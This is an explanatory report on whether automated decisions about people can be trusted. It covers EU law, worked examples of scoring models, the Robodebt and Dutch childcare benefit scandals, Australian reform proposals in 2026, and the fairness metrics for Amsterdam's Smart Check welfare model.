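# Trustworthy Algorithmic Decisions: What Testing, Auditing and Redress Would Have to Provide, and How Far the Law Provides Them

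## What is an algorithmic decision, and when does it deserve trust?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially shapes, whether by fixed rules or by a learned model. Landlords, employers, courts, insurers, police forces and public agencies use software this way, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), an overview by the American digital-rights group EFF. Even a caseworker who signs a refusal because software flagged the case has made an algorithmic decision. If the signature is a formality, the decision is solely automated, meaning that no person had a meaningful part in it.

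Two EU laws come up often in this field. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data and limits solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. The 2024 EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and places its main requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Those requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). EU legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

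### Rules, scores and language models

Software reaches a verdict in roughly three ways, and they differ in how easily an outsider can find a mistake.

A fixed rule is a test that a person writes in advance and software applies to every case. For example, a claim fails if the claimant's savings exceed a limit. Anybody who can read the rule can compare it with the statute behind it, which makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, used simple averaging and still wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients.

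A learned score comes out of past cases. A lender's supplier collects the records of earlier borrowers, notes who repaid and who defaulted, and runs a statistical procedure that finds the weights which best separate the two groups. Logistic regression is a standard method. With invented weights, it looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3 + 1.2m + 2d

Here p is the estimated probability of default, m is the number of payments missed in the past year, and d is the share of income that already goes on debt. For an applicant with one missed payment and 40% of income going on debt, the sum is −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1, which converts to a default risk of about 27%. Without the missed payment, the sum is −2.2 and the risk is about 10%. The weight of 1.2 came from fitting the model to the records, not from a person's choice, so it may be wrong if the records were wrong or came from an unusual group of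 borrowers.

A language model works directly from documents in the case file, such as the application letter, bank statements or CV, and follows an instruction in ordinary prose to produce a summary, rating or recommendation. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), distinguishes such generative systems, which can handle a wide range of tasks, from machine learning that performs one specific task. In practice, nobody can identify the weight a language model gives a missed payment, and a small change in the instruction may change the rating. Even a summary can decide a case, because an official who reads only the summary does not see what the model left out.

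The kind of software also determines which law applies. Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm that the Act covers only systems that meet this definition. A recital in the Act excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people, as the law firm Orrick discusses in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). According to the National Law Review's summary of the guidelines, spreadsheets and predictors that only take an average are also excluded.

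It is harder to tell whether the AI Act covers scores learned from data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the guidelines exempt logistic regression only where it is used to speed up mathematical optimisation, and that the Act still covers a regression that decides who is eligible for public assistance. That reading seems right, since the model then makes the decision. But the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out, so the courts may draw the line elsewhere. A person who wrongly loses a benefit loses the same amount whichever kind of software made the error. The GDPR does not make this distinction and applies to personal data whatever the software does with them.

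### Who knows what in a loan application

If a software firm builds the scoring model above and sells it to a bank, the firm is the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies a decision system (the "developer" in American laws). The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people. A woman who applies to the bank for a loan is the affected person, the person the decision is about, who usually did not choose or buy the system.

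The bank is the deployer because it controls the system. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. The customer types the questions, but the bank is likely to count as the deployer because it controls how the chatbot responds. The applicant is an affected person, and the Austrian regulator RTR notes that affected persons are not among the "actors" under the AI Act, which include providers, importers and deployers.

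The firm knows which records it used, what weight each fact carries and how often the model erred in the firm's own tests. But it has never seen this bank's applicants, and it may not know where the bank sets its cut-off or what the loan officers do with the score.

The bank knows the cut-off because it chose it, for example refusing anyone who scores above 20%. It also knows whether its officers overrule the score. It can see how approved borrowers repay, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the firm treats the weights as a trade secret, the bank may be unable to explain a particular refusal.

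The applicant sees a refusal. She knows that the missed payment on her file is a mistake, but neither organisation does. If the record were corrected, her risk would drop from 27% to 10% and the loan would be approved. She has no way of telling that the mistake matters, and she may not even know that software took part in the decision. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that people are often unaware of AI that affects them. The European Commission acknowledges on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a result, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. The page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan among its examples of high-risk AI.

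One of the two organisations can also be held responsible for a system that the other knows more about. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. In the loan case, the bank would then be liable for a model whose weights it has never seen.

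### Trust and trustworthiness

Should the applicant trust the bank's decision? In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that people can hold with or without evidence. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing they trust, and evidence can support it or count against it. O'Neill cites a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those figures measure attitudes to whole professions, so they don't help a patient judge a particular doctor.

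More trust is therefore a poor target. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, and parents who refused the measles vaccine trusted too little and put their children at risk. As O'Neill put it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." On this view, a bank that raises public confidence in its scoring model without improving the model has made matters worse.

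When people have no alternative, their behaviour is not much better evidence of trust than opinion polls are. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), drawn from the Reith Lectures, O'Neill observed that people who mistrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, so continuing to drink it is some evidence of trust. People cannot opt out of most algorithmic decisions, so going along with them shows neither trust nor mistrust. For example, if a ministry reports two million completed online claims, this shows that the claimants needed the money, but not that they trusted the system.

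O'Neill looks for evidence of trustworthiness in signs of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation in relation to a specific claim or commitment. These signs are hard to find because the untrustworthy have good reason to hide what they are, and outsiders cannot follow expert work directly. Audit and other forms of accountability are supposed to help by giving institutions a reason to behave well and giving non-experts something they can use in deciding whom to trust. A system can achieve the first without the second. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from liability even though many patients cannot understand what they are signing. Similarly, a thousand-page technical file on a credit model could make the engineers more disciplined without helping the woman who was refused a loan decide whether to trust the model.

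O'Neill also claims that two or three decades of stricter accountability have brought declining trust. This broader claim is weaker than the point about usable evidence, which does not depend on it. The evidence for the decline comes from polls, which O'Neill treats as a poor guide in the same lecture, and in 2002 O'Neill doubted that people who said they trusted less actually did. Even if trust did decline as auditing increased, that would not show that auditing caused the decline.

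### How "trustworthy AI" became a policy goal

The phrase entered European policy from mixed motives. In April 2018 the European Commission adopted an AI strategy that combined more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. That June it set up a group of 52 experts to write ethical guidelines. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. A draft in December 2018 drew more than 500 comments, and the final text followed on 8 April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary. Smuha explains that the group attached a list of practical questions for developers so that signing up to the guidelines would not become an empty PR exercise.

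The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. People must be able to oversee the system. The system must be safe and reliable, protect personal data, be transparent enough for its decisions to be traced and explained, treat people without unfair bias, and benefit rather than harm society and the environment. The seventh requirement is accountability, which includes auditability and accessible redress.

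About six weeks later the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. By the time of its 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The current text calls for giving people harmed by an AI output the information they need to challenge it. The preamble also describes trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread of AI and as something to turn into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The aims of protecting people and selling AI may sometimes conflict.

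The AI Act then turned the aspiration into law. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues that the 2019 guidelines form the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness, although the Act's preamble only encourages providers to adopt further requirements from them voluntarily. The legal version of trustworthiness is narrower than the ethical one. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), which discusses the Commission's proposal for the Act, describes trustworthiness in it as fundamentally a matter of managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Once a statute fixes the meaning of trustworthiness, a provider can satisfy it by carrying out the prescribed steps, but those steps may not give an affected person good grounds for trust.

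Some of the sharpest criticism came from a member of the expert group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In a piece that appears as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, so he objected to the idea and the politics more than to the list of requirements. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* (Freiman, 2022) quotes his charge that the whole story is "a marketing narrative invented by industry". The group's make-up lends this charge some support. Loi's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the draft guidelines, counts 24 business representatives and five civil society representatives among the 52 members.

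The conceptual complaint rests on a distinction between trust and reliance. When a clock we rely on stops, we are disappointed but not betrayed, because only someone who could have honoured a commitment can betray us. Freiman reports that several philosophers would therefore speak of "reliable AI". Others reply that this sense of trust is too narrow, since people do trust guide dogs, prostheses and institutions. The disagreement matters little for decisions about people, provided one specifies who is to trust whom or what, as Loi asked the expert group. In the loan case, the applicant has to judge an arrangement that includes a model, a firm and a bank, and the firm and the bank can make commitments and break them.

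The worry about unearned credit is harder to dismiss, because "trustworthy AI" can become the name of a product category before anyone has produced evidence that the products deserve it. Freiman also warns that people who think of software as trustworthy may assign it responsibilities it cannot bear and lose sight of the humans behind it. In the example, the familiar phrase "the system turned you down" would hide the fact that the bank turned the woman down when it chose 20%.

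### What a decision needs in order to deserve trust

Assurance is any process that produces evidence that a system meets stated requirements, for someone who must rely on that evidence. An audit is a form of assurance that examines a system or organisation against stated criteria. The organisation's own staff, a contractor or an independent third party may carry it out. Because an audit is not necessarily independent, its readers should ask who did it and who paid for it.

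O'Neill argues that people need trust because guarantees are never complete, and so they will sometimes misplace it. A decision that deserves trust needs good evidence beforehand and a way to put things right afterwards. Six requirements cover both.

1. The decision needs a lawful basis and a sound method. The bank must have the right to use the data and to decide in this way, and the calculation must answer the question it is there to answer. Perfect arithmetic on the wrong quantity fails here.
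2. Someone must test the system, before use and during it, to find out how often it is wrong and for whom. There are several measures of fairness, and they can conflict.
3. Someone independent of the provider and the deployer must be able to check the results. The firm that sells the model has an interest in good figures.
4. A person with the time, the information and the authority to change the outcome must be available to review it. An officer who sees only "27%, refuse" has nothing to review.
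5. The affected person must receive notice that software took part, and reasons specific enough to act on. "Your credit profile did not meet our criteria" would leave the applicant where she was; "one missed payment in March" would send her to look for the receipt.
6. There must be redress, meaning reversal of a wrong decision, compensation for its effects, or both, with enforcement behind it. The bank might correct the file and still leave her to pay for the dearer loan she took out elsewhere in the meantime. Unless a regulator or a court can compel it to do more, whether she gets that money back depends on the bank's goodwill.

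## How have automated decisions harmed people on a large scale?

Official inquiries have examined two welfare scandals in unusual detail, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands. In both, a public agency demanded money that people did not owe, or far more than they owed, and kept doing so for years after someone with legal training had objected.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Centrelink, Australia's welfare-payment service, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It was meant to recover overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the inquiry. Centrelink compared the income a person had reported when claiming benefits with the income on file at the Australian Taxation Office. If the two differed, it sent a notice asking the person to check, confirm or update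 the figures. If it received no better evidence, it used income averaging.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax data gave totals for longer periods, which averaging spreads evenly across the fortnights. If someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, her annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Dividing by 26 assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

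To see how that becomes a debt, suppose, using invented rates, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. She claims only while out of work, reports her income truthfully and correctly receives A$600, so she owes nothing. But at the averaged income of A$1,000, the benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200. The scheme would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in all. It could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$5,720.

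Income averaging does no harm to a person with steady wages. But many people on benefits have irregular wages, as an expert who reported to the inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The expert found averaging "completely inconsistent" with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

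Averaging also shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. Someone who claims a debt must ordinarily show that it exists, but under Robodebt the tax data served as the main evidence and the recipient had to disprove the debt, as passages reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describe. Recipients had to find payslips from casual jobs several years earlier. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

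Counts of Robodebt's victims vary because some cover debts that Centrelink claimed and others cover money it actually took, sometimes through debt collectors or by seizing tax refunds. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Neither count includes the worst harm. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the inquiry.

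### The rulings that changed nothing

As a safeguard, anyone who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that reviewed Australian federal decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal and its predecessors for almost 40 years, gave the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. He held that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging lacked "sufficient strength of evidence", according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

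The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, neither appealed the rulings nor stopped the scheme. Carney told the inquiry that the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. An appeal would have moved the case to the tribunal's second tier, where the findings would have become public. Without an appeal, the first-tier rulings stayed private and were binding only in the individual claimant's case. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's report as finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted never having read a key 2017 ruling.

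In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the later Labor government said that at least 424 tribunal cases had gone against income averaging. That is about one case for every thousand of the more than 400,000 people with unlawful debts. Appealing to the tribunal worked for people who knew about it and used it, but nobody applied the correct rulings to everyone else in the same position.

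The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. A class action that had begun by then secured money for people affected by the scheme, which the tribunal had not done.

### What the Royal Commission found and what the victims received

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated Robodebt under the former judge Catherine Holmes. It heard 115 witnesses and reported on 7 July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage the prime minister quoted the same day (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy. She wrote in the report's preface, reprinted in the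 Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that it was remarkable how little interest anyone had taken in whether the scheme was legal.

Few of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern software. Several deal with legal advice. The Commission recommended that proposals for new policies state whether they need a change in the law, and that lawyers not leave unwelcome advice in draft indefinitely. It also recommended that the department bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions that matter beyond the single case. Two recommendations address automation directly. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which agencies would tell people about automation, give them a clear path to review and let independent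 experts examine the underlying rules. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The class action had already been settled when Holmes reported. Press reports value the 2020 agreement at A$1.2 billion to more than A$1.8 billion, but most of that was refunds of the victims' own money or cancelled debts they had never owed. The Conversation breaks the cash down into A$751 million in refunds and A$112 million in interest. Split evenly among the 381,000 people the government had taken money from, the interest would have come to a little under A$300 each. Nobody received anything for distress, illness or a damaged credit record.

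The inquiry's hearings brought out evidence that the victims' lawyers had not seen when they settled, and in 2024 two group members sought to appeal on the ground that the first settlement was no longer fair, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains. Holmes had advised against a compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and preferred a general increase in welfare payments, SBS reported. In September 2025 the government nevertheless agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The attorney-general, Rowland, described this in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* as the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

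The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The lawyers proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid an averaged debt, and A$350 to A$1,000 for people who had paid nothing but could prove other losses. People who choose individual assessment can receive up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience and up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Close relatives of people who died can claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and the relatives became ill as a result.

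Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones to begin in mid-2028. A person with a serious injury from a 2016 debt notice may therefore wait twelve years. People also had to register to get anything, even though the government knew who they were and had written to them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance. It covers most of the nursery or childminder's bill month by month, parents pay the rest, and the authority settles the account after the year ends. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule when settling. For example, if childcare cost €12,000, the benefit might cover €10,000 and the parents would owe €2,000. If they could prove that they had paid only €1,700, the authority reclaimed the whole €10,000, rather than €300 or a proportionate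 share of the benefit.

From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to help decide whose papers to examine. The model, a learned score like the one described for the loan applicant, rated benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the country's privacy regulator, reported that between March 2016 and October 2018 the model's inputs had included whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Non-Dutch parents can be entitled to the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, so the regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021, more than three years after the indicator had been removed from the model, it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

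The officials who manually checked applications that the model had rated as risky were not told the reasons for the rating, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. They therefore could not tell a sound suspicion from a prejudiced one, and the check did not protect parents from a bad score as it should have. The authority then demanded large bundles of documents from parents, often without saying what was missing. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the authority also refused an ordinary payment plan, and a debt of tens of thousands of euros fell due at once.

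A fraud team, not the model, singled out some of the best-documented families. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of around 300 families solely because they used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that it suspected of fraud. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers disregarded her advice. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation that August, but had no power to order it.

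The courts were the safeguard with real power, but for years they did not protect Dutch parents. Parents appealed and lost because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the statute required full recovery. The tax authority could cite those judgments whenever anyone complained that the rule was cruel. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and found that the same statute left room for proportionality. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. While the court misread the statute, an appeal offered Dutch parents even less hope than it offered Centrelink claimants in Australia, where a tribunal ruled correctly but officials ignored it.

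In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The committee blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself, which had demanded tough action on fraud and passed the law. The cabinet resigned the following month.

The Dutch government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 and relief from many debts, and parents with larger losses could apply for more. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 about 69,000 people had applied, and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Working out what each family had lost through a forced house sale, a divorce or a failed business took far longer than making the flat payment, and under plans made in 2025 it was to continue into 2027. Compensation in the Netherlands is more generous than in Australia, but it remains unfinished in 2026.

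### Did the algorithms cause the harm?

Many lawyers regard both scandals as failures of law and administration in which the software played a minor part. Robodebt strongly supports this view. The scheme was unlawful because the department treated an average as proof of a debt, and it would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done the simple averaging by hand. The calculation had no bugs, so testing the software against its specification would have shown that it did exactly what the department had asked for.

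The Dutch case is more mixed, and an invented example helps to separate its parts. There are two groups of 10,000 families, one Dutch and one foreign, and 10% of the families in each group have a €300 gap in their paperwork. The model sends 2% of the Dutch families and 6% of the foreign families for a check, but it is no better than chance at finding the gaps. The checks therefore catch 20 Dutch families and 60 foreign ones.

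| | Dutch families | Foreign families |
|---|---|---|
| Families caught | 20 | 60 |
| Total reclaimed if each repays its €300 gap | €6,000 | €18,000 |
| Total reclaimed if each repays €10,000 | €200,000 | €600,000 |

The recovery rule multiplied the damage by 33 for everyone, and the model tripled it for foreign parents. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the harm more evenly, while a fair recovery rule would have prevented most of it but left the discrimination in place. On these figures the law did more harm than the software, but foreign parents had separate grounds for complaint against each. When Amsterdam later tested its own welfare-fraud model for bias, it was addressing only the problem of discrimination.

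The lawyers' argument also leaves out scale. Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff examined about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, and they could ask employers for missing details. The automated scheme sent that many notices in a week because it dropped that step and left the work to the recipients. At the old pace, staff applying the same unlawful method by hand would have taken about 20 years to reach 400,000 people, and the tribunal would have had time to respond. Automation made the savings look large enough to put in a budget, which gave ministers and officials a reason to avoid hearing that the method was unlawful.

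So the claim is right about where the error lay, but it understates the software's part in the harm. A law that regulates only machine learning would not have covered Robodebt. The EU AI Act probably would not have either, since the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that merely take an average.

### Australia's proposals in 2026

Three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had accepted recommendation 17.1, but the recommendation was only to consider legislation. Consultations followed in 2024 and early 2025.

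On 20 July 2026 six ministers published a list of AI safety priorities, including a framework "to better regulate the use of automated decision-making within federal agencies", which the attorney-general is to develop (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*). The release gave no date or draft text for the framework. It presented the framework as part of AI policy, but the wording covers automated decisions in general, and a law responding to Robodebt would need to keep that wider scope.

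For most of a year, an automated tool decided how much home-care funding older Australians received, and human assessors could not override it even when they thought it was wrong. Complaints, an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a revolt in the Senate forced the government to allow corrections, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

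On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill to set one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. The Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill would implement recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Robodebt royal commission, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. Agencies would have to tell people when automation had determined an outcome and ensure that a human could override high-risk decisions. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems, which would help fill a gap in public knowledge. At least 23 agencies were using automated decision-making, but only four said so explicitly on their websites, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

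The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) includes a machine-written summary of the bill. According to the summary, the bill would also require agencies to assess risks before automating, generally bar them from automating discretionary judgements, and give the Ombudsman new powers of review and audit. The tracker's entry for 7 September shows the bill at its second reading in the House of Representatives, with no vote recorded.

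A ban on unlawful automation, which the summary also lists, would have done little to stop Robodebt, because the scheme was already unlawful and officials continued it anyway. The audit power looks more useful. Carney could decide only the case in front of him, whereas an auditor could have asked how many other debts were based on the same average. The Dutch Ombudsman's recommendation achieved little in 2017, so much would depend on whether departments had to act on the auditor's findings.

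The government is unlikely to support the bill while preparing its own, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*, and a spokesperson for the attorney-general said the department was still consulting widely. A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make and what personal information the programs use, as techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports. Such a policy could have told a Centrelink claimant in 2016 that a program was using her tax records, but probably not that it was dividing her annual income by 26.

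## Can testing show that a system is accurate and fair?

A lawyer could check Robodebt's averaging against the statute, but no statute gives the right weights for a learned score. Developers usually test such a score by running the model on past cases kept out of the training data, comparing its output with the recorded answers and counting the mistakes. They may also check whether the mistakes fall more heavily on some groups.

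Amsterdam did all this for a welfare model called Smart Check, and was unusually thorough. Rotterdam told the journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that it had never run code to see whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency told them it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam also tried its model on real applicants and disclosed the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, points out that such evidence is scarce for public-sector systems.

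### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by MIT Technology Review. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

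A flag did not lead automatically to a refusal. Under the procedure in *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the tool, one investigator checked whether the flag was justified, a colleague carried out the investigation and a third official decided on the benefit.

The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. In the loan example, every missed payment added the same 1.2 to the sum, whereas this kind of model could learn that a second address adds little and a fifth adds a lot. Staff could still see how much each feature contributed to an applicant's score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

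The model did not use gender, nationality or age as features, and the team avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that bias often arises because a model bases decisions on sensitive information such as age or gender. But if the remaining features are correlated with that information, leaving it out does not remove the bias.

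The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled each one as worth investigating or not, and the city admitted that they did so subjectively. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

In May 2022 the team ran the model on applications from the previous year or so. Experts then reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

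The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, nobody could have known whether the model would treat a given group better or worse than the caseworkers did.

### Four ways to count the mistakes

A confusion matrix sorts people by whether the model flagged them and whether it should have. Lighthouse Reports published the original model's error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. We can use these to calculate the matrix for 1,000 people in each group.

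| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Worth investigating but missed | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly left alone | 226 | 393 |

Four common measures of fairness come from the same table. Each compares the groups on a different fraction.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
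| False discovery rate (FDR) | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

For instance, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants is 177 ÷ (177 + 226), or about 44%. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often wrong. It was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures.

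The measures answer different people's questions. An investigator opening a flagged file wants to know the false discovery rate, because it gives the chance that the work will be wasted. For an applicant who has filled in everything correctly, the false positive rate matters more, and it was 44% for a non-Dutch applicant and 26% for a Dutch one. Equal shares flagged, known as statistical parity, would mean that no group faced more investigations than another, whatever the investigations found. (The impact ratio used in American hiring audits also compares selection rates.)

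Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and it rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the false positive share divides wrong flags by the whole group, including the people who were worth investigating. The city could therefore have met its own standard and still put non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating at greater risk than their Dutch counterparts. Suppose it had brought the share to 15% for both groups, or 150 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 403 were not worth investigating, and the wrong flags would have hit 37% of them, compared with 28% of the 530 Dutch applicants in that position.

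### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is truly worth investigating, and let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of those people whom the model flags. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × TPR people.

Next come the wrong flags. If the false discovery rate is one third, there is one wrong flag for every two right ones. In general there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrong flags for each right one, so the model wrongly flags N × p × TPR × FDR / (1 − FDR) people. To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of people who were not worth investigating, N × (1 − p):

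FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

The published figures are also enough to calculate p, the share of applicants worth investigating. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. Those not worth investigating were therefore 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants, so p was about 59.7%. The same calculation gives about 47.0% for Dutch applicants. The true positive rates were about 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch applicants.

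Suppose the model had the same false discovery rate (36%) and true positive rate (52%) for both groups. For non-Dutch applicants, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1.48 × 0.5625 × 0.52, or about 43%. For Dutch applicants, it gives 0.89 × 0.5625 × 0.52, or about 26%. These are almost the rates that the original model produced. So the difference in p is enough to produce nearly the whole gap in false positive rates, even if a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the model catches the same share of problem cases in each.

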